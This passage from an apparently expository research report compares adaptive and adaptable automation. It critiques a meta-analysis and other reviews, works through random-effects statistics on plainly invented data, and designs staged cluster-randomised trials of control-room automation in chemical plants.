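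The closest candidate is a conference paper on automation in industry. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. The estimates are in units of g, and positive values mean an improvement, so a positive value for workload means lower workload.

| Outcome | Pooled estimate (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
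| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated, but wider |

### A different comparison

These figures don't show whether adaptive or adaptable automation works better. Johnson counted a condition as adaptive if either the system or the user could start a shift in control, and compared such conditions with static automation or manual work. This grouped adaptive and adaptable automation together. A workload estimate of 0.50 could result if both kinds helped equally, or if one helped a great deal and the other not at all.

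The control conditions also differ, with some studies using manual work and others static automation. Suppose that any automation improves workload by 0.8 compared with manual work, and that letting control shift improves it by another 0.2. Studies with a manual control condition would then find a benefit of 1.0, and studies with a static one would find 0.2. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 0.6, of which 0.4 would come from having automation and only 0.2 from shifting control. Johnson does not report separate estimates for the two kinds of control condition.

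Johnson did classify the studies by who had authority over the shifts, which could have allowed an indirect comparison. The paper gives no estimates for those groups, and they would not have been very informative. If adaptive automation beat fixed arrangements by 0.5 and adaptable automation beat them by 0.3, each with a margin of error of 0.25, the difference would be

0.2 ± √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.2 ± 0.35.

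The two estimates would also come from experiments with different tasks and participants, so even a clear difference between them might not be due to who decided when the automation changed.

Johnson cites the Swiss cabin experiment (Sauer, Kao and Wastell, 2012) as a study that found no clear benefit of one mode over another. The experiment had two adaptive groups and one adaptable group. Control could shift in all three, so there was no static or manual condition, and the experiment does not meet Johnson's inclusion criteria. If Johnson did include it, the adaptable group may have served as the "non-adaptive" control, because the Swiss researchers called it their control condition. The result would then count for or against adaptable automation depending on which side of the comparison the adaptable group was on.

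### Estimates that readers cannot check

Readers can't tell whether the Swiss experiment is among the 35, because the paper has no table of included studies. Half of the 22 entries in its reference list are books, frameworks, reviews or work from before 2000, which leaves 11. With two more studies that Johnson mentions in the text but leaves out of the list, a reader could identify at most 13 of the 35. Under PRISMA, a widely used checklist for reporting systematic reviews, authors should cite every included study and give its individual result, which would let another researcher repeat the calculation.

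The estimates are also heavily rounded. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the estimate, but their precision should differ somewhat because different numbers of studies usually measure performance, safety and workload. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 could hide such differences, and Johnson marks the figures as approximate. Johnson also calls the effect on workload large, although researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium.

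Johnson's method section lists Cochran's Q and I², two standard measures of how much results vary between studies, among the statistics reported, but neither appears in the results. Johnson also describes checks for publication bias but doesn't give their outcome. Johnson writes that the type of trigger significantly affected the results, with the largest benefits for triggers based on the operator's state and the smallest for performance triggers. That ranking would matter to designers, but Johnson gives no figures for it. In the conclusion, Johnson calls for open data so that researchers can do this kind of analysis.

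Some of Johnson's references do not match the journal records. Johnson attributes the Swiss experiment to Sauer, Nickel, Wastell and McKenna and places it in issue 10 of *Ergonomics*, pages 1173 to 1188. Sauer, Kao and Wastell wrote the article, which is in issue 8, pages 840 to 853. Johnson's link leads to the MEDLINE entry for *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation* (2012), which has the correct issue and pages. Johnson also places a 2004 article by Kaber and Endsley in *Ergonomics*, under a shortened title. The reference list of *On the effectiveness of performance-based adaptive automation* (2016) gives the correct journal, *Theoretical Issues in Ergonomics Science*. Two of Johnson's links carry a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT. The tag is evidence of how someone found those records, but it does not show how Johnson calculated the estimates.

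Wrong page numbers do not make an effect size wrong, but they matter more here because readers have only the summary and cannot check the data behind the estimates. Johnson's general finding that flexible automation tends to outperform fixed arrangements is plausible and agrees with several individual experiments, but the specific values are too uncertain to use for planning a study or choosing a system.

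### What the reviews conclude and where they looked

Other authors have reviewed the literature without pooling the results. *Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Design* (Prinzel and Kaber, 2006), a review for NASA, used an online database search to survey work relevant to future air traffic systems. It treated the effects of adaptable automation on performance, workload and situation awareness separately from the choice of triggers for adaptive systems. Much of the later literature has also kept these topics separate.

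*Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022), a short review, found about ten publications on adaptive automation for each one on adaptable automation. It calls direct comparisons "particularly scant" and concludes that the few available favour adaptable automation on preference, task performance and workload. The extra strain from the performance trigger in the Swiss experiment fits that conclusion. But Bailey and colleagues found the reverse for workload, and the drone experiment that Calhoun co-authored had mixed results on performance. Three of the direct comparisons, with drivers, gearbox assemblers and Army pilots, appeared after the review. With so few experiments, a reviewer's conclusion can depend on which ones they include.

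A systematic review published a year later tends toward the opposite conclusion about performance. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, searched five databases for work on automation design from 2013 onwards. Of the 7,591 records left after removing duplicates, they kept 44 that mentioned "adaptive automation". Fourteen of these reported empirical findings. The reviewers grouped the findings by theme and did not calculate effect sizes.

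Saghafian and colleagues conclude that overall performance tends to be better with adaptive automation, while situation awareness and trust tend to be higher with adaptable automation. They found conflicting evidence on workload. They report that a 2018 study by Park, Endsley and Padir found better performance and lower workload with adaptive control, while a 2013 article by Sauer, Nickel and Wastell associates lower workload with control by the operator. They also note that Calhoun reached the opposite conclusion on performance, and they ask for more research.

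None of the eight projects that supply the main direct comparisons is among those 14 articles. Four appeared before 2013 and two after the search. The other two, the robotic-arm and steering experiments, fell within the search period but may have been left out because of their terminology. Saghafian and colleagues acknowledge that filtering on "adaptive automation" may have excluded relevant articles. The filter would have removed any study that described its subject only as adaptable automation or function allocation.

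The Army review by Vogl and colleagues covered aviation over roughly the same decade. They searched four databases for "aviation" together with combinations of terms such as "adaptive automation" and "mental workload", but did not include "adaptable". They collected 2,555 records, removed 1,229 duplicates, and narrowed the rest to 133 articles by reading titles and abstracts. Only 13 of the 133 applied adaptive automation in some form. Most of the others were reviews, design specifications or discussions of what such a system might do.

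Vogl and colleagues found the 13 systems "difficult to directly compare" and instead extracted 40 design recommendations from them, which they condensed to ten by their own judgement. They recommend allocating tasks dynamically based on the pilot's mental state, but also always allowing pilots to intervene by hand. None of their 13 summaries describes a test of adaptive against adaptable control. Saghafian and colleagues also searched systematically, on nearly the same subject and period, but the two reviews have no articles in common, even though five of the 14 that Saghafian and colleagues selected concerned aerospace.

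The Army's screening also helps in interpreting the ten-to-one ratio, because much of the larger literature, on adaptive automation, concerns sensors and designs and contributes nothing to a comparison of control modes. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, explains why better sensors are not enough. Correctly detecting a change in a pilot's condition does not show that the pilot is about to make a mistake or that taking over a task would help, and each of those claims needs separate evidence.

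### What pooling the direct comparisons would take

A proper meta-analysis needs an outcome that the experiments share, and performance is a poor candidate. One experiment measured it by gauges reset, another by lane position and a third by the robot's cycle time. Even within Montgomery's first experiment, adaptive control appears better or no different depending on whether performance is measured on the gauges or the reservoirs.

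Workload is more promising, because several experiments used the NASA-TLX or a similar scale. Two of them report average ratings for both modes on a scale from 0 to 100. Workload was 15 points lower with adaptive control in the brain-signal study by Bailey and colleagues, but 1 point lower with adaptable control in the Army pilots' experiment. The unweighted average difference is 7 points in favour of adaptive control. With only two studies that disagree this much, however, the 95% confidence interval extends about 100 points either side of that average, which covers almost every difference possible on the scale.

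Adding the within-person experiments on other scales requires a correlation that researchers rarely report. To compare d_z with the d from a between-group study, a reviewer has to know how closely people's scores under the two modes are related:

d = d_z × √(2(1 − r)).

Converting a within-subject effect size (d_z) to d requires r, the correlation between participants' scores in the two conditions. A d_z of 0.60 becomes a d of 0.38 if r is 0.8, but 0.71 if r is 0.3. The correlation also affects how precise the study appears, because the sampling variance of d is proportional to 1 − r. The study would seem 3.5 times as informative with r = 0.8 as with r = 0.3. When reviewers guess r, their guess therefore partly determines the result of the meta-analysis.

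They can recover it if the researchers report the standard deviation for each mode and the standard deviation of the differences. If both modes have a standard deviation of 16 points and the differences have one of 10, then

r = (16² + 16² − 10²) / (2 × 16 × 16) = 0.80.

Experiments with several outcomes or several adaptive conditions cause another problem. Suppose a study of pilots supplies four performance scores, each with a sampling variance of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.6 with the others. The average of the four has a variance of

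0.10 × (1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.07.

Treating the scores as four separate studies would make the variance appear to be 0.025 and give the pilots nearly three times the influence they should have. Johnson describes two sound remedies: averaging the effects within each study, or using standard errors that allow for the overlap. The second works poorly with few studies.

The Swiss experiment compared two adaptive groups with the same adaptable group, so these comparisons are not independent either. A reviewer could merge the adaptive groups, but this would hide the difference between their triggers.

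Differences in what triggers a change in automation are the hardest to deal with. An average across experiments that used brain signals, road position, distance from a robot and falling performance as triggers would not describe a system anyone would build. Triggers can also differ in how often they reassign tasks. Vogl cites an experiment in which triggers based on heart rate did so more often than triggers based on performance. Analysing each trigger separately would avoid combining such different systems, but would leave only one or two experiments for most triggers.

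### Six invented experiments

A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between experiments and estimates the average and spread of those effects. The example below uses invented numbers for six experiments, each with 16 people per group. A positive g means that adaptive control lowered workload more than adaptable control did.

| Invented experiment | g | Trigger | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
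| A | 1.0 | Place on the road | Driving |
| B | 0.7 | Place on the road | Driving |
| C | 0.4 | Place on the road | Driving |
| D | 0.1 | Performance | Process control |
| E | −0.3 | Performance | Process control |
| F | −0.7 | Performance | Process control |

With 16 people per group, each result has a sampling variance of about 2/16 = 0.125. Because the experiments are the same size, the pooled estimate is their average, 0.2.

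Cochran's Q compares the scatter of the results with what chance would produce. The squared distances from the average add up to 2.00, so

Q = 2.00 / 0.125 = 16.

If all six experiments had the same true effect, Q would be about 5 on average, one less than the number of experiments. The share of the variation beyond chance is

I² = (16 − 5) / 16 = 69%.

I² is a proportion and does not show how far apart the true effects are. For that, the analysis needs their standard deviation, τ. The observed variance of the six results is 2.00/5 = 0.40, and subtracting the part due to chance gives

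τ² = 0.40 − 0.125 = 0.275, so τ = 0.52.

The standard error of the average effect is √(0.40/6) = 0.26. With six studies, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect extends 2.57 standard errors on either side, from −0.46 to 0.86.

A designer who wants to know what will happen in the next system needs a prediction interval, which also includes the spread of the true effects:

0.2 ± 2.57 × √(0.275 + 0.26²) = 0.2 ± 1.50.

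The interval runs from −1.30 to 1.70. If workload ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, the next system's true effect could plausibly be anything from 21 points in favour of adaptable control to 27 points in favour of adaptive control. This range is itself uncertain because six studies give a poor estimate of τ, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.5.

Larger experiments would hardly help, because even with 64 people per group, the prediction interval would still extend 1.47 either side of the average if the true effects varied just as much. With 24 experiments of the original size, the confidence interval would shrink to between −0.07 and 0.47, but the prediction interval would run from −0.92 to 1.32. Researchers would then know the average effect fairly well but still couldn't say which mode suits a particular system.

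The solution is to explain why the results vary. In the invented data, adaptive control is better by 0.7 on average with the road trigger and worse by 0.3 with the performance trigger. Within each group of three, the results vary no more than chance predicts. Either the trigger or the task could therefore account for all of the disagreement, because every driving experiment used the road trigger and every process-control experiment used the performance trigger. The real experiments have much the same problem. Melman and colleagues used place triggers in a car, while other experiments used performance triggers in simulated plants and drone control.

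Six experiments can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. A reviewer who tries dividing them by trigger, task, participants' experience, display and year of publication has a good chance of finding a division that appears to explain the results.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of Johnson's missing figures. If 35 experiments with 12 people per group all had the same true effect, the pooled estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.14, but Johnson's margin is 0.25. If all 35 contributed to the performance estimate, the wider margin would imply a τ of about 0.6 and a prediction interval from roughly −1.0 to 1.7. The alternative is that far fewer than 35 studies measured performance. Either way, an average benefit of 0.35 would not guarantee that the next flexible system would improve performance.

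### Results that nobody published

Meta-analyses can also be misleading if researchers publish significant results but not the others. This exaggerates effects and could make the evidence about two control modes look more contradictory than it is.

If the control mode never made a difference and many laboratories compared groups of 12 people, about 5% of them would find a significant difference by chance, half in favour of each mode. If journals published only those results, the published effects would average about 1.0 standard deviations in one direction or the other. Reviewers would see strong evidence both for and against adaptive control, and might spend years looking for a moderator to explain a conflict produced by chance and selective publication.

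The published literature includes inconclusive results. Sauer, Kao and Wastell found no clear winner on performance, and *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* reports many non-significant differences. Selective publication may still affect which outcomes researchers emphasise and whether they report a failed trigger at all. An engineer whose adaptive system performs no better than a manual button might adjust the trigger's threshold, test again, and publish only the version that works.

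To look for missing results, reviewers often use a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its precision. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing, one side of the plot is empty. Egger's regression tests for the same asymmetry. Both methods are unreliable with fewer than about ten studies, and neither would detect the two-sided selection described above, because it would leave the plot symmetrical. Asking laboratories for their unpublished experiments would be more useful than any statistical correction.

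### What shared data would change

With each participant's original data, reviewers could calculate the within-person correlations instead of guessing them. They could also score the experiments the same way, for example by using only the mental-demand ratings from those that used the NASA-TLX.

Logs of every shift would be even more valuable. Direct comparisons confound the control mode with the amount of automation, and most articles report at best an average for each condition. With logs, reviewers could compare people who had similar amounts of automation under the two modes, or check whether workload rose just after an unexpected shift. These comparisons would be observational, because people who choose more automation differ from those who choose less, but they could show whether the confound is large enough to explain a result.

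Researchers who cannot share individual records because of privacy or military security could still publish one table with the average and standard deviation of every outcome under each mode, the standard deviation of the differences, and the number and duration of the shifts.

Sharing data would not make up for the small number of participants. Among the direct comparisons with known sample sizes, only about 170 people worked under adaptive or adaptable control. Pooling their data might narrow the estimate for workload and show which early results depended on a scoring choice, but it could not separate the effect of a trigger from that of the task it always came with. To separate them, researchers have to test several triggers on the same task, as the Swiss experiment did with two.

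## What would a field-valid test require?

None of the direct comparisons followed professionals through months of their own work, so pooling the data cannot show how adaptive and adaptable automation would compare in that setting. A field trial could show this if researchers gave every group equally good automation, randomised enough workplaces, and found another way to study failures too rare to observe during the trial.

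### What the nuclear regulator is missing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs such evidence because companies are developing this kind of automation for new reactors. For *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a review for the agency, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) searched the literature, consulted specialists and visited one of the designers. They use "adaptive automation" to cover both adaptive and adaptable systems. Their two nuclear examples, from General Electric and Électricité de France, are both adaptable because they change the degree of automation only when the operator orders it.

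O'Hara and Higgins found few adaptive or adaptable systems in real use. Most of the experiments they reviewed used simplified simulations and students with little training, and they want the results confirmed with professionals in real settings. There is also almost no research to help designers determine at what threshold a trigger should fire, how many different arrangements an operator can keep track of, or how long each should last so that the next change isn't disruptive. Some experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so they could not isolate the benefit of adapting. Only one experiment specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people detect failures.

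The agency's own safety reviewers have similar gaps in their guidance. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* that the guidance is adequate for monitoring and failure detection, but not for triggers or operators' changing roles. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (Morrow and Hughes Green, July 2026) still lists the division of work between people and machines among the NRC's current research topics.

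### Three arms

It would be better to start in chemical plants that make harmless products than in nuclear plants, because mistakes would be less serious. The test could use a group of such plants, each with one control room where five crews of four operators work in rotation. In each plant, a computer could take over routine pump and valve adjustments in any of four sections. The separate emergency shutdown systems would stay as they are.

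The trial would have three arms. In the adaptive arm, a trigger switches sections to computer control and back. In the adaptable arm, the operator makes each change with a single key press, and the change lasts until the operator reverses it. The third arm keeps current practice, because both new modes could turn out to be worse. Current practice is unlikely to be purely static, since operators can usually switch individual controllers to manual.

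Operators in the adaptive arm would need a way to take back control of a section from the computer. The test would be purer without this option, but few plants would accept it. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, reviewed 25 years of adaptive cockpit systems and reported that operators often refused to use them in realistic settings unless they could control or override them. If operators in the trial reversed most of the computer's decisions, the adaptive arm would in practice be adaptable, and the researchers would have to report it as adaptable.

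Operators in all three arms need the same information, so every screen would show who controls each section and when that last changed. The trigger's estimate of workload should appear in both new arms or in neither, because Vogl and colleagues concluded that showing pilots such an estimate affects their workload. Hiding it is simpler and prevents it from acting as a prompt in the adaptable arm. The trigger would still run silently in the adaptable and current-practice arms, so researchers could see when it would have acted and what the operators did instead.

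The computer would log every transfer of control: the time, the section, who or what started it, the trigger's estimate, the state of the plant, and whether the operator reversed it. An independent group should hold these logs, because operators who think their manager will read them may use the automation in ways that make them look competent.

Six months of use would give operators time to learn when to hand over a section, and to stop using the feature if they dislike it. The researchers would treat the first month as a settling-in period and base the main comparison on the last two months.

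### Testing the trigger first

Researchers would learn little about adaptive control from a trial with a poor trigger, so they have to test the trigger separately. It could run for three months at two plants outside the trial, recording when it would have shifted control but not actually shifting it. Operators would rate their workload with one tap at random moments. The researchers would set the threshold using data from half of the crews and check it on the other half, because a threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it.

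Researchers should also set the pass mark in advance. For example, the trigger might have to recognise at least 75% of the moments when operators report being overloaded, while causing no more than one unnecessary shift in automation per operator per working day. If the trigger failed, its designers would have to revise it before the trial could begin.

O'Hara and Higgins warn that a workload estimate hovering near the threshold could make control switch back and forth. They suggest borrowing from the methods control rooms use for "chattering" alarms, which turn on and off repeatedly. The computer could take over a section when estimated workload passes 70 out of 100, return it only when the estimate falls below 50, and wait at least ten minutes between changes. The ten-minute wait is a guess, so the silent test should include several values.

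### Randomising people, crews or sites

Randomising individuals would not work in these control rooms, because four crewmates run one plant together and a shift of control in one section affects the flows that the others are watching. It is the most efficient choice when people work separately, as drivers do in their own cars.

Researchers could randomise whole crews instead, with the computer changing modes when a new crew logs in. Every plant would then run several modes, which removes differences between plants from the comparison. But each crew inherits the plant in the state the previous crew left it. Crews also talk to each other, and operators fill in for absent colleagues on other crews. An operator who learns a useful habit under adaptable control may bring it to a crew in the adaptive arm, which would make the modes look more alike than they are.

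Randomising sites avoids most of this mixing, because everyone in a control room uses the same mode. This design, a cluster-randomised trial, needs more people because operators at one plant share equipment, managers and products. Their ratings therefore resemble one another, and each additional operator adds less information.

### How many control rooms?

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain the usual correction. Researchers first work out the sample for individual randomisation and then multiply it by the design effect,

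1 + (n − 1) × ρ,

where n is the number of people per site and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between sites.

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes 64 people per arm if researchers randomise individuals. With 20 operators per site and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is

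1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

Each arm therefore needs 64 × 1.95 ≈ 125 operators. That is 6.25 sites' worth, so seven sites.

Seven sites per arm is slightly too few. The power would be about 78%, because researchers have to estimate the variation between sites from a handful of them. Several of the formulas that Rutterford and colleagues give add one site per arm for this reason, and with eight the power rises to about 84%. Three arms would then take 24 plants and 480 operators.

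The intraclass correlation is the least certain number in this calculation. If it were 0.10, each arm would need 186 operators at ten sites, and if it were 0.02, five sites would be enough. Rutterford and colleagues note that estimates of the correlation are often very uncertain, and that adjusting for each person's pre-trial score is arguably the best way to reduce it. Operators should therefore rate their workload for a month before the new modes start.

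Recruiting more operators at each plant would help much less than recruiting more plants. A plant with 20 operators provides as much information as about 10 unrelated people, and one with 40 as much as about 14. For the same reason, losing one of the eight plants in an arm would remove more information than losing three operators from every plant.

Randomising crews could reduce the required sample, but mixing between crews could cancel that reduction. Crewmates deal with the same events, so their ratings might correlate at 0.15, but with only four people in a crew the design effect would be 1.45. Each arm would need 93 operators, or 24 crews, and 15 plants could supply all three arms. If mixing shrank the true difference from 0.50 to 0.35 standard deviations, the required sample would double.

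### Letting each plant try both modes

In a cluster crossover trial, each plant uses both new modes, in random order. Comparing a plant with itself makes the trial more efficient, as *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* (2024) explains. Assume that operators' changes in workload between modes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that seasons, maintenance and other plant-wide events add another 4 points to each plant's average change. The standard deviation of those average changes is then

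√(10² / 20 + 4²) ≈ 4.6 points.

A crossover trial with six plants, three starting with each mode, would have almost a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points. A parallel trial would need 16 plants for the same chance.

A crossover trial risks carryover from one mode to the next. After three months under adaptive control, operators may be somewhat out of practice at deciding when to hand over a section, and a short break would not fix this. The design is therefore better suited to studying routine workload than habits or manual skills. It also loses half of the chances to observe a crew's first encounter with a failure, because crews have already experienced one by the time they change modes.

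A stepped-wedge trial starts every plant on current practice and moves them to the new mode one group at a time, in random order, until all of them have it. Companies often introduce equipment gradually anyway. According to *The unrecognized role of fidelity in effectiveness-implementation hybrid trials*, this design also needs fewer sites than a parallel trial when sites differ greatly.

Switching plants to the new mode one by one confounds its effect with the passage of time. If six plants switch over seven months, the average month under the new mode comes 2.7 months later than the average month under the old one. If workload were falling by a point a month at every plant for some other reason, researchers making a simple comparison would wrongly attribute a 2.7-point reduction to the new mode. They can adjust for the trend, provided they model it correctly. Hemming and Taljaard (2020),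 in *Reflection on modern methods*, consider the risk of bias greater than in a parallel trial, especially with a small number of dissimilar sites, as a group of chemical plants would be.

When a stepped wedge trial's main purpose is to measure an effect, delaying the treatment at some sites is ethically justifiable only if there is real doubt about its benefit. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* therefore rejects the common idea that the design suits treatments already known to work. But if the treatment will be phased in regardless, randomising the order gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations.

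A stepped wedge would also compare one new mode with current practice, but the open question is how two new modes compare, and the parallel trial is better for that. If a company has already decided to install adaptive control everywhere, a stepped wedge may be the only trial available. *The relative efficiency of staircase and stepped wedge cluster randomised trial designs* (Grantham, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) examines a variant in which each site collects data only for a limited time before and after its switch.

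### Outcomes and stopping rules

The sample of 64 per arm is based on a judgement that the smallest difference in workload that matters is 8 points on the NASA-TLX, half of a standard deviation of 16. Operators could help check this by rating their workload on ordinary days and on days when a crewmate is absent. If an absence adds about 8 points, that is a difference that matters to the people who run the plant. The same eight sites per arm would also be enough for an equivalence test with limits of 8 points in either direction, so a finding of no difference would be informative.

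Workload should not be the only main outcome, because the mode that automates most would probably score best on it. A second main outcome could be the time that temperatures, pressures and flows spend outside their limits, which the plant records anyway. A mode would count as better only if it lowered workload by a meaningful amount and did not increase this time by more than an agreed margin, such as 10%. Requiring success on both outcomes reduces power. If each test had an 84% chance of success and the two were independent, the chance of success on both would be about 71%. Adding a ninth plant to each arm would bring that chance back to nearly 80%.

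Other measures can explain the result. O'Hara and Higgins recommend tracking trust and the loss of manual skills, and point out that researchers seldom measure teamwork, even though automation can change who does what within a crew. They quote Skraaning and Strand, who examine the lowest scores as well as the average when judging a new control room. A mode that helped 39 crews slightly and left one unable to control the plant would look good on average.

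Before the trial starts, the researchers should register the outcomes, margins, trigger version and planned analysis. They should analyse every plant in the arm it was assigned to, even if its operators stopped using the new feature, because disuse is part of how a control mode performs in real work.

An independent committee would need the power to stop an arm for safety. If each plant normally has one unplanned shutdown every two years, eight plants should have about two in six months. At that rate, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so the committee could reasonably pause the arm at six. This safeguard is weak, because even if the new mode tripled the rate of shutdowns, the count would reach six only about 55% of the time. The committee should therefore also review near misses as they happen.

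Stopping a trial early because one mode seems better is harder to justify. Checking the results five times, each time at the usual 5% threshold, raises the risk of a false positive to about 14%. Stopping early would also miss the later months, when skills fade and people abandon features.

### Failures too rare for the trial

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening illustrates how many participants a study may need when the outcome is rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers registered the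 trial and decided in advance that the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 20% higher than with the standard method.

The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20%, but could not show whether AI reduced interval cancers. This precision depended on the number of cancers, and the trial needed almost 106,000 women to observe about 175.

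Sixteen chemical plants with one unplanned shutdown every two years would need almost 22 years to produce 175 shutdowns. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for comparing event rates in a cluster trial:

sites per arm = 1 + 7.85 × [(r₁ + r₂) / y + k²(r₁² + r₂²)] / (r₁ − r₂)².

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates in the two arms, y is the years of observation at each plant, and k measures how much the true rate varies between plants, relative to its average. If one mode cut the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 a year, a test with half a year of observation at each plant and a k of 0.25 would need 192 plants per arm.

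Milder failures are more common. If the automation ran continuously and failed once every 1,000 hours, eight plants would have about 35 failures in six months. Researchers could use the logs to measure how long operators took to respond to each. But the failures would differ in kind and difficulty, and they would happen to whichever crew was on duty.

Training simulators can fill this gap. Researchers should not introduce faults into a running chemical plant, but operators already expect to practise emergencies in a simulator. The operators would agree beforehand that one of their sessions during the trial might include an automation failure, without knowing which session or what kind of failure. The researchers would explain the fault to the operators the same day and give the employer only group results, so that nobody's job depended on the outcome.

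A first-failure design gives one observation per crew, and eight plants have 40 crews. If outcomes for crews at the same plant are slightly correlated (0.05), those 40 crews provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. An experiment with 40 crews per arm would then have nearly a 75% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of crews noticed the fault in one arm and 80% in the other.

News of a fault would spread quickly within a plant, so researchers could prepare several faults of similar difficulty and assign them at random. Some should be simple pump faults and others false sensor readings.

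Researchers can then use the field logs to check the simulator. If crews at the plants with slow responses in training also respond slowly to similar failures at work, researchers can have more confidence in the simulator results. If response times in training and at work are unrelated, or if one mode looks safer in training and the other looks safer at work, they should not use the simulator to choose between modes.

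### A precedent from military helicopters

In the 1990s, the US Army took an adaptive system, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, from the simulator into flight. It used the mission plan, sensor data and the crew's actions to estimate what two helicopter pilots were trying to do, and rearranged their displays accordingly. For example, it could replace navigation symbols with information about a threat.

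*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) reports a test of the associate before the flights, with four two-person crews in a full-mission simulator. Each pilot first had about 14 hours of classroom teaching and 11 hours of simulator training. The crews flew with and without the associate but always had the same advanced sensors and weapons, so the comparison isolated the adaptive software better than many laboratory experiments do. The pilots rated their workload at 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference.

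The researchers had set a pass mark of 3.5 out of 5 for each display function, and three of the four functions they tested directly reached it. The eight pilots could turn any function off, but all of them left every function on during their full missions.

Flight tests followed. Lopez reports in *Flight International* that a prototype Apache made more than 91 flights in two months under an $80 million contract. Miller and Dorneich also count over 90 flights, but say the tests lasted twelve months.

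The programme is a good precedent for the order of testing and the quality of the baseline, but a weaker one for comparing control modes. The software was designed to allocate tasks between the pilots and the machine, the function closest to adaptive automation, but the simulator test omitted it for lack of time and money. The test also had no adaptable version in which pilots rearranged the same displays with a simple command.

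A large number of flights also does not make up for a small number of crews. If four crews had shared 90 flights, and results from the same crew correlated at 0.3, those flights would have given about as much information about pilots in general as one flight by each of 12 crews.

### Cost, safety and changing software

Measurement would cost relatively little. If each of the 120 crews spent two hours on the simulator test, it would take 960 operator-hours, about four times as many as the Swiss cabin experiment. Most of the money would go on building two kinds of automation, installing them at 16 plants and supporting them for six months, which is hard to justify for research alone. A company that already plans to buy such a system for all its plants would face a smaller extra cost, since it could randomise which plants get which version first.

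Safety is a more serious objection, because experiments are hardest to run in the plants where the answer matters most. Limiting the trial to routine adjustments, keeping the emergency systems separate and allowing operators to take back control would reduce the danger, but would also limit what the trial could show. A trial on routine adjustments in a plant with a harmless product would not show which mode is better during a reactor emergency, so most of the evidence on that question would have to come from simulator tests.

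Software can also change before the trial ends. Gommers and colleagues enrolled their first participants in April 2021 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026. A control room trial would be shorter, but a supplier could still release an update within six months. Freezing the software is the cleanest solution, but safety fixes should still be installed.

Updates are easiest to handle in a parallel trial, because all arms can receive them on the same day. In a stepped-wedge trial, an update in the fourth month would affect more months under the new mode than under the old one. An update to the trigger alone is harder to handle, since it changes only the adaptive arm. The researchers could report the periods before and after it separately, but the estimates would be less precise. If the trigger learns continuously from new data, they should describe the result as a test of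 the whole arrangement, including how the supplier maintains it.

### A cheaper programme in stages

Few organisations would pay for 24 plants at the outset, and they would not have to. Nuclear engineers already have a model for spreading the work out. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) describes a series of coordinated tests, which can reduce the risks of a new design and increase confidence in the final result. For the chemical plants, the stages might look like this:

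| Stage | Scale | Question | Reason to stop or redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trigger | 2 plants, 3 months | Does the trigger recognise overload? | It misses the pass mark |
| Low-cost simulator | 24 operators, both modes | Do operators understand each shift of control? | They often lose track of who controls a section |
| Training simulator | 20 crews per mode | How quickly do crews notice a first failure? | One mode causes dangerous delays |
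| Crossover trial | 6 plants, 3 months per mode | Does routine workload differ? | The modes are equivalent and no other outcome justifies a larger trial |
| Parallel trial | 24 to 27 plants, 6 months | Which mode works better after months of use? | The committee finds evidence of harm |

The early stages cost little because they need little or no change to a working plant. In 2012 the NRC started a project to buy a low-cost simulator for studying how people perform in control rooms. A yoked control, which replays one operator's shifts of control to another, also belongs in such a simulator because it would be unacceptable in a live plant.

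The middle stages would supply numbers that the final trial needs. The crossover trial would give a first estimate of the intraclass correlation and show how many operators drop out. A test in the training simulator with twenty crews per mode could reliably detect only differences in response time of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, but a difference that large would justify redesigning a mode before installing it.

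Researchers would do better to stop when the confidence interval excludes any difference that matters, or when a system misses a pass mark fixed in advance. They should not require a significant result at every stage, because that rule would discard good designs when experiments are small.

Each stage should test the trigger, the automation and the displays together. Miller and Dorneich recall that teams building cockpit associates were often tempted to develop the parts separately and combine them at the end, which rarely worked. They also found that people often changed their minds about how they wanted to interact with such a system after even a short time using one. Operators should therefore try a working version before anyone fixes the design for the larger trials.
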